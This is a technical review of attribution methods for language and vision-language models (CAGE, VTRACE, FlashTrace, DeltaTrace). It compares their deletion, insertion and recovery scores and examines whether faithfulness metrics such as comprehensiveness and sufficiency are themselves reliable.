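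VTRACE then divides the whole matrix by its largest entry, whereas CAGE divides each row by its sum. Credit in VTRACE can therefore grow along a chain. If every entry had the same value $w$, the total from token $i$ to token $j$ would be $w(1+w)^{j-i-1}$. With $w = 0.01$, a token 100 positions before token $j$ would get about 2.7 times as much credit as the token immediately before $j$, because more paths lead from it to $j$.

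VTRACE's final score corrects for this by multiplying the credit a token sends to the response by one plus the credit it receives from earlier tokens. When all the entries are equal, the two position effects cancel and every token gets the same score. The drawback is that the score also counts paths that only pass through a token, so a punctuation mark that collects information from the words before it can rank highly.

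### Scoring a whole span at once

Tracing credit token by token is slow because each token of the reasoning needs its own attribution. CAGE saves time by working with sentences instead of tokens. Pan and colleagues' FlashTrace keeps individual tokens but changes the order of the calculation.

FlashTrace builds on Information Flow Routes, which computes a proximity score for each response token separately. FlashTrace first adds up what a source token $j$ contributes to all the positions in a span $S$, and then computes proximity once. An attention head's contribution from $j$ to position $i$ is a weight times a vector, $\alpha_{ij} v_j$, and the vector is the same for every position. We can therefore take it outside the sum:

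$$\sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij} v_j = v_j \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij}$$

For a span of 1,000 tokens, this means adding 1,000 numbers and scaling one vector, instead of handling 1,000 vectors with thousands of coordinates each. With a 5,000-token target, FlashTrace took less than 20 seconds, while Information Flow Routes took over 38 minutes. The gain is much smaller when the target is short. On question-answering prompts of 4,096 tokens, FlashTrace took 9.1 seconds and Information Flow Routes took 12.7, but AttnLRP was faster than both at 2.6 seconds.

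Adding contributions before scoring them can also lose information. If a source token contributes (4, 0) at one position and (−4, 0) at another, the contributions cancel and the token scores zero, even though it affected both positions. Pan and colleagues mention this risk but say they did not see it harm their results.

To trace credit through the reasoning, FlashTrace repeats the calculation in passes called hops. The first pass explains the answer and gives a score $w_t^{(0)}$ to each reasoning token $t$. These scores become the weights for a second target, which combines the reasoning tokens' vectors $y_t$:

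$$Y^{(1)} = \sum_{t \in T} w_t^{(0)}\, y_t$$

The second pass explains this combination, so it looks for the source of the reasoning that mattered most to the answer. If $\rho_k$ is the share of credit that pass $k$ gives to the reasoning, the final scores for the prompt tokens are

$$w_{\text{final}} = w^{(0)}_{\text{prompt}} + \rho_0\, w^{(1)}_{\text{prompt}} + \rho_0\rho_1\, w^{(2)}_{\text{prompt}} + \dots$$

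For example, suppose the reasoning receives 90% of the credit in the first pass and 70% in the second, and the prompt receives the rest. The prompt then gets 10% directly and another 0.9 × 30% = 27% from the second pass. The other 63% is still in the reasoning. Pan and colleagues use one extra pass in their deletion tests and ignore the credit that remains in the reasoning.

### Dividing up the measured change

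DeltaTrace avoids the absorption problem by explaining the log-probability of the entire response, including the reasoning. It works as follows:

1. Score the stored response with the intact prompt, and again with all removable prompt tokens replaced by end-of-sequence tokens. The difference between the two scores is $\Delta F$.
2. Work backwards through the network. At each operation, use the values from both runs to write the change in the output as a weighted sum of the changes in the inputs.
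3. Multiply the resulting slope for each token, $m_i$, by the change in that token's embedding, $\Delta e_i$.

The scores then add up exactly to the measured difference:

$$A_i = \langle m_i, \Delta e_i \rangle, \qquad \sum_i A_i = \Delta F$$

The response tokens are the same in both runs, so their embeddings don't change and their scores are zero, which leaves all the attribution on the prompt tokens.

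For an operation with a single input, the slope is the ratio of two changes that DeepLIFT also uses. Attention is harder because the weights and the value vectors both change. DeltaTrace splits a product's change using the averages of the two runs, written with bars:

$$\Delta(pv) = \bar{v}\,\Delta p + \bar{p}\,\Delta v$$

Suppose an attention weight $p$ is 0.2 in the masked run and 0.6 in the intact run, while a value $v$ rises from 1 to 5. Their product rises by 2.8, from 0.2 to 3.0. DeltaTrace assigns 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 to the weight and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 to the value, which add up to 2.8. Multiplying the ordinary gradient at the intact input by the same changes would give 2.0 and 2.4, which add up to 4.4.

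Similar rules cover the softmax and normalisation layers. *DeltaTrace* also derives rules for Gated DeltaNet, a design that replaces some attention layers with a running memory.

An exact total doesn't guarantee that the individual scores are right. For $x_1$ OR $x_2$, the product rule gives each token 1/2 under both of the formulas that AttnLRP scored differently. But when three tokens must all be present, the scores depend on how the network groups the multiplication. Computing $(x_1x_2)x_3$ gives 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, while computing $x_1(x_2x_3)$ gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Both sets add up to 1, but the Shapley values are 1/3 each.

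### Deletion scores on Qwen3-8B

Pan and colleagues released their prompts and stored responses, and *DeltaTrace* uses the same ones. The table covers 100 competition problems from the MATH dataset and 95 questions from MoreHopQA. All the scores are from deletion tests, so lower is better:

| Attribution | MATH, deletion | MoreHopQA, deletion | MATH, MAS | MoreHopQA, MAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.380 | 0.249 | 0.520 | 0.347 |
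| ReAGent | 0.388 | 0.265 | 0.536 | 0.368 |
| Context length probing | 0.362 | 0.249 | 0.491 | 0.348 |
| AttnLRP | 0.368 | 0.286 | 0.524 | 0.458 |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.354 | 0.146 | 0.490 | 0.228 |
| FlashTrace | 0.348 | 0.128 | 0.446 | 0.205 |
| DeltaTrace | 0.232 | 0.070 | 0.332 | 0.155 |

On MATH, the first six methods are within 0.04 of one another on deletion, and DeltaTrace is far ahead. FlashTrace leads Information Flow Routes by 0.006. Neither paper gives standard deviations, but Walker and Ewetz report 0.09 to 0.15 for a sentence-level test on MoreHopQA with the same model. A similar spread here would give each average a standard error of roughly 0.01. FlashTrace's leads over Information Flow Routes could therefore be due to chance, although comparing the methods on the same examples can detect smaller differences than these standard errors suggest.

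Pan and colleagues also tested the methods on retrieving information from long prompts and tracking variable assignments. Information Flow Routes, an older method, is slow on long responses, but it still beat FlashTrace on one of these ten tasks when scored by deletion and on six when scored by MAS.

Across all 13 tasks, DeltaTrace had the lowest deletion score on ten and the lowest MAS on eleven. It lost on deletion whenever the model had to look up several keys. In these multi-query tasks, the prompt hides sentences such as "The special magic number for X is Y" in unrelated essays, and the question asks for the numbers of two, four or eight keys:

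| Keys in the question | Information Flow Routes | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, deletion | 0.075 | 0.068 | 0.072 |
| 4, deletion | 0.115 | 0.113 | 0.145 |
| 8, deletion | 0.371 | 0.352 | 0.429 |
| 2, MAS | 0.140 | 0.163 | 0.118 |
| 4, MAS | 0.177 | 0.194 | 0.201 |
| 8, MAS | 0.460 | 0.427 | 0.605 |

DeltaTrace did much better when the question asked for eight values of a single key, with a deletion score of 0.116 against 0.183 for FlashTrace. It also ranked more of the hidden sentences near the top in the multi-query tasks, so it didn't lose those by missing the evidence. The reason may be the names of the keys in the question, though nobody has tested this. If the test can delete those names and FlashTrace ranks them higher, the prompt no longer specifies which numbers to report, even though it still contains them.

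The results were similar on Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model that combines attention with Gated DeltaNet layers. DeltaTrace had a lower deletion score than FlashTrace on 9 of the 13 tasks and a lower MAS on 12. It again did worse on deletion in all three multi-query tasks.

DeltaTrace is also about as fast as FlashTrace. On 16 examples, DeltaTrace took 11.4 seconds in total and used at most 18.8 gigabytes of memory, while FlashTrace took 12.2 seconds and used at most 21.5 gigabytes.

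### Does tracing through the reasoning help?

The conference abstract by Pan and colleagues states that a single extra hop "substantially improves faithfulness". Their own measurements on MoreHopQA don't support this:

| Extra hops | Deletion | MAS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.127 | 0.209 |
| 1 | 0.128 | 0.205 |
| 2 | 0.130 | 0.206 |
| 3 | 0.133 | 0.209 |

The first hop barely changes the deletion score, and further hops slightly worsen it. With no extra hops, FlashTrace explains only the answer, as Information Flow Routes does in this comparison, but it still leads by 0.127 to 0.146. Most of its lead on MoreHopQA therefore seems to come from adding up the span before computing proximity, and probably not from tracing the reasoning or having a target closer to the test's.

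A more detailed trace helps a little. Pan and colleagues ran Information Flow Routes on every reasoning token separately and passed the credit back token by token. This scored 0.116, better than FlashTrace's 0.128, but took 11.2 seconds instead of 0.7.

CAGE gives much stronger evidence for tracing. Walker and Ewetz compared five base methods with and without it, on four models and three datasets. CAGE improved both the deletion area and MAS every time, which makes 120 improvements out of 120. For Qwen3-8B on MoreHopQA, the deletion areas were:

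| Base method | Direct scores only | With CAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.305 | 0.230 |
| ReAGent | 0.307 | 0.233 |
| Context length probing | 0.249 | 0.236 |
| Attention × Integrated Gradients | 0.383 | 0.369 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.395 | 0.361 |

Some of the 120 improvements are tiny. On a task where the model lists facts from the prompt, CAGE improved context length probing only from 0.185 to 0.184. The areas can't be compared with those for FlashTrace and DeltaTrace, because Walker and Ewetz delete whole sentences.

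VTRACE benefits even more from tracing through the reasoning. Removing its indirect paths worsened the average deletion area for images and text together from 0.187 to 0.273 and lowered the insertion area from 0.610 to 0.470. Such tracing thus helps several methods, but it doesn't explain why FlashTrace scores well on MoreHopQA.

### Ranking image patches and words together

A vision-language model can draw on both an image and a written question, and attribution scores for the two may be on different scales. In one example in *Tracing the Evidence*, the model correctly counted two dogs in a photograph, but neither FlashTrace nor Information Flow Routes ranked any image patch among the top ten tokens. Many of those tokens were option letters, punctuation and words from the question.

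VTRACE corrects the balance with three extra forward passes. It masks the image, then the text, then both, and measures the drop in the response's log-probability each time. If the drops are $D_I$, $D_T$ and $D_{IT}$, the Shapley value of the image is

$$\phi_I = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(D_I + D_{IT} - D_T\right)$$

and the formula for the text is the same with $I$ and $T$ swapped. Suppose masking the image lowers the log-probability by 20, masking the text lowers it by 50, and masking both lowers it by 60. The image then gets 15 and the text gets 45. VTRACE multiplies all the image scores by one factor so that their total is a third of the text total. The order of the patches among themselves stays the same.

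Removing the correction has a modest effect, raising the joint deletion area from 0.187 to 0.200 and lowering the insertion area from 0.610 to 0.602.

These are the average results over six visual benchmarks on Qwen3-VL-8B, with both image patches and question words removable:

| Attribution | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | MAS deletion (lower is better) | MAS insertion (higher is better) |
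|---|---|---|---|---|
| VTRACE | 0.182 | 0.614 | 0.250 | 0.441 |
| FlashTrace | 0.224 | 0.573 | 0.360 | 0.369 |
| AttnLRP | 0.240 | 0.548 | 0.371 | 0.340 |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.249 | 0.536 | 0.404 | 0.343 |
| Attention rollout | 0.290 | 0.533 | 0.412 | 0.356 |
| ReAGent | 0.331 | 0.375 | 0.491 | 0.178 |

VTRACE also led on each benchmark separately. On other models it lost a few comparisons by small margins, for example to FlashTrace on one deletion test with InternVL3.5-8B (0.103 against 0.101). Its lead doesn't depend on whether the model answered correctly. The comparison leaves out CAGE, which uses the same sum over paths, and DeltaTrace, which appeared a month later.

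### Are the comparisons fair?

The choice of target can matter more than the choice of method. When Pan and colleagues ran FlashTrace on HotpotQA, another set of multi-step questions, with only the last response token as its target, its deletion score worsened from 0.033 to 0.214. That difference of 0.181 is larger than any between the methods' deletion scores on MATH.

FlashTrace's most impressive result comes from an uneven comparison. The model had to complete 133 Python exercises, and the test measured how well each method identified the parts of the request and existing code that mattered. FlashTrace scored 0.013 and Information Flow Routes scored 0.710, where lower is better. But FlashTrace explained all the generated code, while Pan and colleagues describe the competing versions as explaining only the final line. A last line such as "return result" may have little to do with most of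 the request. A fair comparison would run Information Flow Routes on every generated line.

The value of 0.013 is also strange because a rescaled curve with 20 equal steps can't have an area below 0.025 under the trapezoid rule. The code test must have used a different grid or formula. On HotpotQA at 4,096 tokens, FlashTrace scored 0.025 and Information Flow Routes scored 0.040. If the trapezoid rule applies there, FlashTrace already has the lowest possible score, so the test can't detect whether another method is better.

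Integrated Gradients is missing from the comparison on MATH and MoreHopQA. It ran out of memory on most of Pan and colleagues' long prompts, even with 400 gigabytes of memory across five GPUs, so they could not give it a deletion score. This failure is not evidence for or against its faithfulness. In Walker and Ewetz's sentence-level test, it had the worst area of the five base methods on MoreHopQA. On simpler arithmetic problems it scored 0.204, close to ReAGent at 0.202 and leave-one-out at 0.195. These results suggest it would not have led the comparison, but Walker and Ewetz used only 20 steps and a different test.

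DeltaTrace has the opposite problem, because it matches the deletion test almost perfectly. The test makes the same end-of-sequence replacements that DeltaTrace explains, and tracks the log-probability of the same response. The total that DeltaTrace divides among the tokens equals the difference between the deletion curve's two endpoints. In experiments on classifiers and image models, methods often scored better when they used the same replacement as the test, and DeltaTrace could benefit in the same way.

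However, a method can use the same replacement token as the test and still score poorly. Walker and Ewetz's version of leave-one-out, which Pan and colleagues adapted, also inserts end-of-sequence tokens, but it scored 0.380 on MATH. It was at a further disadvantage because it explained only the answer and masked whole sentences. A useful test would have every method explain the full response and would replace deleted tokens with something other than end-of-sequence tokens. If DeltaTrace still led, using the same token as the test could not be the main reason.

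CAGE, FlashTrace, DeltaTrace and VTRACE do not include a random ranking in their deletion tests, so the meaning of many of their scores on text is unclear. If each token had a separate effect on the log-probability and these effects added up, random rankings would average 0.5. In real prompts, deleting almost any tokens may damage the response early in the test, which would lower the random score. The scores of 0.35 to 0.39 on MATH could therefore be good or no better than chance.

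The visual results include both deletion and insertion, which allows a rough check of whether each method beats chance. Random rankings should give equal deletion and insertion areas on average, although taking the running minimum and maximum of the curves would create some gap. VTRACE's insertion area is 0.432 higher than its deletion area, but ReAGent's is only 0.044 higher, so ReAGent may be doing no better than chance here.

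In a reasoning task, blocking attention to randomly chosen tokens can change many of the answers. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced FlowTracer, which follows attention from the prompt to the answer to decide which tokens should get more weight in reinforcement learning. On school mathematics problems, blocking attention to the 20% of tokens with the most flow changed 45.9% of the answers, compared with 29.5% for a random 20%.

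## Does a high deletion score show that an attribution is faithful?

A good score on a deletion test shows that removing the top-ranked tokens changes the output quickly. How strongly the score supports faithfulness depends on how the ranking was made. If the ranking came from attention weights or a backward pass, the score is evidence of faithfulness, because the ranking predicted the deletion results without using them. But a computer can also search for the ranking with the best score, and that ranking will pass the test even if it has other faults.

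### Searching for the best score

Edin and colleagues use beam search to find the highest and lowest possible AOPC. The removal order that such a search returns is itself a ranking of the tokens, so it can serve as an attribution. Zhou and Shah tried this on a RoBERTa classifier of film-review sentences. They searched for the order with the largest gap between comprehensiveness and sufficiency, each averaged over every removal step, and compared it with standard methods:

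| Attribution | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| Random scores | 0.218 | 0.212 |

One order ranked first on both measures. Even the narrowest version of the search, which keeps only one order at each step, beat LIME and ran more than ten times faster.

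Hase and colleagues ran a similar comparison on longer texts, usually allowing each method 1,000 passes through the model per explanation. Their best search starts from ten random sets of tokens and repeatedly tries a neighbouring set, switching to it only if the score improves. It had the best sufficiency on all five datasets in their main results, and the best comprehensiveness in nine of ten comparisons. Even a crude search that draws random sets and keeps the best beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. For ordinary BERT models on SNLI, the crude search scored −1.5 points and LIME scored 20.0, where lower is better.

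The searches lead partly because they could choose a new set of tokens for each cut-off and metric, while LIME had to use one ranking throughout. For example, a search's best 10% of tokens didn't have to include its best 5%. Zhou and Shah's comparison is fairer in this respect because their search also had to produce a single ranking.

### Optimise the metric or abandon it?

Zhou and Shah conclude that anyone who accepts comprehensiveness and sufficiency as measures of quality should use the search directly. By contrast, Ju and colleagues want researchers to stop using removal tests to rank attribution methods, because they think such a test only measures how similar two methods are.

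Both conclusions start from what Zhou and Shah call a duality between definitions and evaluations. Every metric defines an attribution, the one that scores best on it, and every attribution method defines a metric, which rates other attributions by how close their scores are to its own. Because this is true of every metric, including a perfect one, it cannot be a reason to reject deletion tests in particular. Evidence that the top-scoring attribution deserves its rank has to come from outside the metric.

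Zhou and Shah tested whether the search had found an order that works only because of how the model reacts to a few particular fragments. If so, shuffling the order slightly should lower its score sharply. When they added random noise to the ranks, the search's comprehensiveness fell a little faster than that of the other methods but stayed the highest, even when the noise had a standard deviation of four places.

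They also tried other removal metrics. Changing the label required removing an average of 25.2% of the words in the search's order, compared with 28.1% in LIME's. When they removed only the top-ranked word, the label changed in 25.0% of cases for the search, 25.5% for LIME and 26.4% for leave-one-out. These metrics are all variations on the same experiment, so agreement between them is weak support.

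Hase and colleagues give more reason for caution. On SNLI with ordinary models, the best search had a sufficiency of −1.7, meaning the models were slightly more confident when they saw only the selected tokens. On models trained on texts with missing tokens, the same search scored 14.2. Much of its success on the ordinary models may have come from their odd reactions to fragments. But on the clinical-trial reports the score hardly changed (−20.8 and −20.3), so the removed text there may simply have interfered with the model's predictions. Hase and colleagues recommend optimising the metrics openly, but only for models trained on texts with missing tokens.

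Searching explicitly for the deletion order with the highest score makes sense for someone who wants to know which removals would change the output most. The resulting score describes the model and is not evidence that the search is a good attribution method. The search also returns only an order, so it doesn't show how much more important one token is than another.

### Planting the answer

An attribution method can compute its own comprehensiveness score from the model and the input alone, whereas a classifier can't look up the labels of its test set. Zhou and Shah observe that the method can't compute its own score in a test with planted evidence, because it has no access to the list of planted words.

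Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, set out a careful version of such a test:

1. Choose a rule by which certain marker tokens determine the label.
2. Take copies of real texts, insert the markers at random positions, and set the labels by the rule. Add these copies to the original data, which makes it 20% larger.
3. Train one model on the enlarged data and another on the original data.
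4. Test both on texts that all contain the markers. The first model should get nearly everything right, and the second should do no better than chance.
5. Count how many of the markers each attribution method ranks at the top.

They used three rules. In the simplest, a single marker decides the label. In the second, the marker counts only if another special token is also present. In the third, two markers appear in every planted text and their order decides the label. For the two harder rules, they also put one of the tokens alone into some ordinary training texts without changing the label, so that a model could not rely on it by itself.

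In the step 4 check, models trained on the enlarged data got at least 99.7% of the planted texts right, while the others got 50%. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points on average.

Bastings and colleagues found that some of the most popular versions of attribution methods did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that others had dismissed as too simplistic worked remarkably well for BERT. Details such as the choice of baseline, or whether to explain a logit or a probability, could change the results significantly. In one example, they compared methods on a BERT sentiment classifier, using a sentence that contained the name "eastwood". One gradient method gave that token the highest score, while LIME and Input×Gradient gave it the lowest. A developer who suspected that the model was relying on actors' names would learn little from these conflicting scores.

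Zhou and Shah ran their own planted tests and included beam search. They made the original labels random, so that only the planted words could predict them, and measured what share of the planted words each method ranked at the top:

| Attribution | One added word | One added sentence | Sentence added to one class only | Replaced words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
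| LIME | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| SHAP | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| Gradient | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Random scores | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

Beam search is clearly ahead only when one class has an added sentence and the other has none. Zhou and Shah explain that this case matches the deletion test, because deleting the sentence turns the text into a typical member of the other class. When both classes have added sentences, deletion leaves a text that belongs to neither. Conversely, the gradient method had by far the worst comprehensiveness of the real methods, but it found 70% of the planted words in the second test, almost as many as the 72% found by the best methods.

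The planted answer key is also imperfect, because a model may not use every word in it. A model that sees "A total waste of time." may need only "waste", and a faithful attribution would then rank the other words low. The problem is worse for the replaced words, which made up 27% of the average text. A model could ignore most of them and still predict the label, so a score of 0.60 may accurately reflect the model's behaviour.

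The same doubt applies to Bastings and colleagues' ordered pairs. The first marker in the text always matches the label, so a model that ignored the second marker would still pass the check in step 4. The single markers in ordinary texts make this less likely, but the check doesn't rule it out. Planted tests are therefore most reliable for a single marker, which is also the easiest case for most methods. Success with a single marker doesn't show that a method can find evidence spread thinly over an ordinary review.

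Mariotti and colleagues' metric TextFocus avoids retraining the classifier by joining sentences from different classes into one text. An attribution for "positive" should give its positive scores to the sentences from positive reviews. This assumes that each sentence moves the classifier's prediction toward that sentence's label. But a positive review may well contain a word that the model treats as negative, such as "bonehead" in Li and colleagues' example.

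### Evidence recovery against deletion

Retrieval tasks also have a known answer, because the researcher knows which sentences of the prompt contain the facts. The recovery rate usually counts how much of that evidence is in the top 10% of a method's ranking. *DeltaTrace* reports both recovery and deletion for the tasks in which Qwen3-8B must look up several keys:

| Keys in the question | FlashTrace, recovery | DeltaTrace, recovery | FlashTrace, deletion | DeltaTrace, deletion |
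|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46.3% | 67.2% | 0.068 | 0.072 |
| 4 | 39.6% | 47.2% | 0.113 | 0.145 |
| 8 | 7.7% | 13.6% | 0.352 | 0.429 |

In every row, DeltaTrace recovers more of the evidence but has a worse deletion score. The newer Qwen3.5-9B shows the same pattern. With eight keys, DeltaTrace recovers 14.6% of the evidence and FlashTrace 10.7%, but DeltaTrace's deletion score is worse (0.403 against 0.370).

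DeltaTrace's eight-key result is only slightly above chance, and FlashTrace's is below it, since a random ranking would put 10% of the evidence in the top 10% of tokens. Even a perfect ranking might not reach 100%. If each of the eight hidden sentences had 20 tokens, the evidence would total 160 tokens, but the top 10% of a 1,024-token prompt is only 102 tokens, so recovery could not exceed 64%.

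The key names in the question may explain part of the disagreement, because ranking them first can improve the deletion score but lowers recovery. Recovery also counts every token of a hidden sentence, including the words "The special magic number for", even though removing them may have no effect. Pan and colleagues also mention that when the evidence is spread over many tokens that each contribute a little, FlashTrace spreads its scores thinly, and key tokens can drop out of the top group.

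The contrast is even sharper on HotpotQA. In *DeltaTrace*, AttnLRP selected every supporting fact for 87.5% of the 48 questions, the highest share of the seven methods, but its deletion score of 0.155 was the worst. The recovery test adds up each sentence's positive scores and selects up to 30% of the passage, while the deletion test ranks single tokens. A method can therefore find the right sentences and still rank many of their tokens poorly.

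### How much the recovery protocol matters

Recovery rates can change drastically with the rules for computing them. Pan and colleagues and *DeltaTrace* both test Qwen3-8B on tracking variable assignments through two steps, and both select the top 10% of tokens, but their results are very different:

| Attribution | Recovery in Pan and colleagues | Recovery in *DeltaTrace* |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 6.0% | 26.7% |
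| ReAGent | 4.5% | 26.7% |
| Context length probing | 13.0% | 29.1% |
| Information Flow Routes | 13.6% | 81.2% |
| AttnLRP | 21.2% | 83.4% |
| FlashTrace | 69.8% | 72.4% |
| DeltaTrace | – | 93.8% |

By the first set of figures, FlashTrace is far better than AttnLRP. By the second, AttnLRP is better by 11 points.

The main documented difference is that Pan and colleagues rank all the input tokens, while *DeltaTrace* ranks only those in the body of the passage. AttnLRP and Information Flow Routes probably gave their highest scores to tokens outside the passage, such as the question. Leaving those tokens out would move the assignments up the ranking. FlashTrace's results change little, although *DeltaTrace* also ran it with three extra hops instead of one.

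Neither paper discusses the discrepancy, but results on the other retrieval tasks support this explanation. *DeltaTrace* kept the original selection of tokens for the hidden magic numbers, and AttnLRP's recovery on those tasks is almost identical in the two papers (21.5% in both with two keys).

Ranking only the passage's tokens is reasonable for a user who wants to know where in a document an answer came from. Ranking the whole prompt is better for testing whether a method wrongly gives high scores to tokens in the question or formatting. A recovery rate means little unless the paper states which tokens were ranked, and it should be reported alongside the rate for a random ranking. In Pan and colleagues' version of the test, leave-one-out and ReAGent both did worse than the 10% expected by chance.

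### Tests of the metrics

According to Shanklin and colleagues, Chan and colleagues (2022) compared faithfulness metrics by how often each scored real attributions as more faithful than random ones. Zhao and Aletras later used this test, called diagnosticity, for their soft metrics.

Zhou and Shah found a clear failure in *insertion rank correlation*, which restores tokens from least to most important and measures how steadily the model's output rises. Random scores got 0.599, higher than every real method, and LIME came last with 0.342. The reason may be that a good ranking leaves the decisive words until the end, so the output fluctuates without a trend for most of the test and jumps in the last few steps, whereas a random order spreads those words out and the output rises more gradually.

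Two metrics may both pass the random test yet measure different things. Tomsett and colleagues (2020) applied reliability tests from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, to metrics for saliency maps. According to Shanklin and colleagues, Tomsett's team found that the metrics did not measure the same notion of fidelity. If so, an average over several such metrics would have no clear meaning.

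Another approach is to remove parts of the prompt at random, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues do in one of their tests of ContextCite. They remove random sets of sources, add up the scores of the sources that remain, and check whether ranking the altered prompts by these sums gives the same order as ranking them by the actual probability of the response. This test uses the same altered prompts for every method, whereas a deletion test creates different prompts for each ranking. Random removal also reveals redundant evidence, because some prompts will lack both copies of a fact.

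The test still favors ContextCite, because ContextCite's scores also come from random removals, just as a test that deletes single tokens favors leave-one-out. Using new random sets checks whether the scores predict the effect of removals they weren't computed from, but only for prompts with about half their sources missing. The result is weaker evidence about small changes to the intact prompt.

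Some researchers check whether similar inputs get similar attributions, instead of removing tokens. Ju and colleagues discuss an attack called ExplainFooler, which changes a few words of a sentence while keeping its meaning and the model's prediction. Changing fewer than 10% of the words on average lowered the rank correlation between the old and new attributions by over 20%. The attack's inventors concluded that Integrated Gradients and LIME are fragile. Ju and colleagues reply that the model may have processed the two sentences differently. The unchanged label is weak evidence against this, since with two labels even random reasoning would give the same label half the time.

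### Three metrics that reverse one another

Disagreements between metrics can occur even when nothing is wrong with the measurements. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with a small model of four tokens whose output ranges from 0 to 20. Adding a token never lowers the output. The values that matter here are:

| Tokens present | Output |
|---|---|
| All four | 20 |
| All but token 1 | 8 |
| All but token 2 | 17 |
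| All but token 3 | 18 |
| All but token 4 | 19 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 5 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 |
| One token or none | 0 |

One attribution ranks tokens 2 and 3 highest, and another ranks tokens 3 and 4 highest. Keeping only tokens 2 and 3 gives an output of 7, while keeping only 3 and 4 gives 6. The first attribution therefore has the better (lower) sufficiency score, 13 against 14. Removing tokens 2 and 3 leaves tokens 1 and 4, which give an output of 5. Removing 3 and 4 leaves tokens 1 and 2, which give an output of 1. The second attribution therefore has the better (higher) comprehensiveness score, 19 against 15. All four outputs are exact, so the two metrics would still rank the attributions differently under more careful measurement.

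A third attribution gives each token exactly the drop caused by removing it alone. It has an infidelity of zero if the test removes one token at a time, but it comes last on both of the other metrics. We can also compute the AOPC of all three from the same outputs:

| Scores for tokens 1 to 4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency, top two (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness, top two (higher is better) | AOPC (higher is better) |
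|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 | 16.5 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 | 14.5 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 | 15.25 |

The attribution with the worst comprehensiveness at two tokens has the best AOPC because its first deletion, token 1, lowers the output by 12. The attribution that scores best over a full deletion curve can therefore differ from the one that scores best at a single point.

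Shanklin and colleagues trace such conflicts to different ways of reading a list of scores. A reader might take the scores to show that the output depends on the top tokens, that those tokens are enough by themselves to produce the output, or that each score predicts the effect of a change. Each reading needs a different test, and the choice between them has to depend on how people will use the explanation.

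### Choosing a test for a refused loan

Their example is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed computing Shapley values for the difference between the applicant and an approved reference applicant, and listing the factors with the largest values. Shanklin and colleagues describe an applicant with four problems. A short credit history and high use of existing credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently.

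Suppose the notice has room for two reasons. The two interacting factors each have a Shapley value of 2, so the notice leaves them out and lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the lender had the wrong figure for the applicant's use of credit, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

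The other criteria would produce different notices:

| Criterion | Reasons listed |
|---|---|
| Largest Shapley values | Late payments, inquiries |
| Largest effect of changing one factor (leave-one-out) | Credit history, use of credit |
| Largest drop from changing both listed factors (comprehensiveness) | Late payments and either interacting factor |
| Highest log-odds from the listed factors alone (sufficiency) | Late payments, inquiries |

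Leave-one-out would help this applicant most in finding a single error to correct. It would fail when either of two problems alone is enough to cause the full penalty, as in the OR example. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't propose a universal replacement for Shapley values. They ask the lender to justify dividing up joint effects, because the notice is also supposed to help people correct errors and improve their applications.

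The reference applicant plays the same role as the replacement for a removed token, and the purpose of the notice makes it clearer which applicant to choose. The notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, so the natural comparison is with someone who only just qualified. The official interpretation of the regulation gives a similar example, which uses the average scores of applicants at or slightly above the passing mark. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a much stronger applicant, at the 75th percentile in the favourable direction on every factor.

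For language models too, the right test depends on how the attribution will be used. Comprehensiveness suits a developer who plans to strip a suspicious phrase from every prompt, because it measures what happens when the phrase is removed. Someone who wants to shorten a long prompt without changing the answer needs sufficiency. For a reader checking the source of a quoted figure, it is more useful to test whether the attribution recovers that source within the document.
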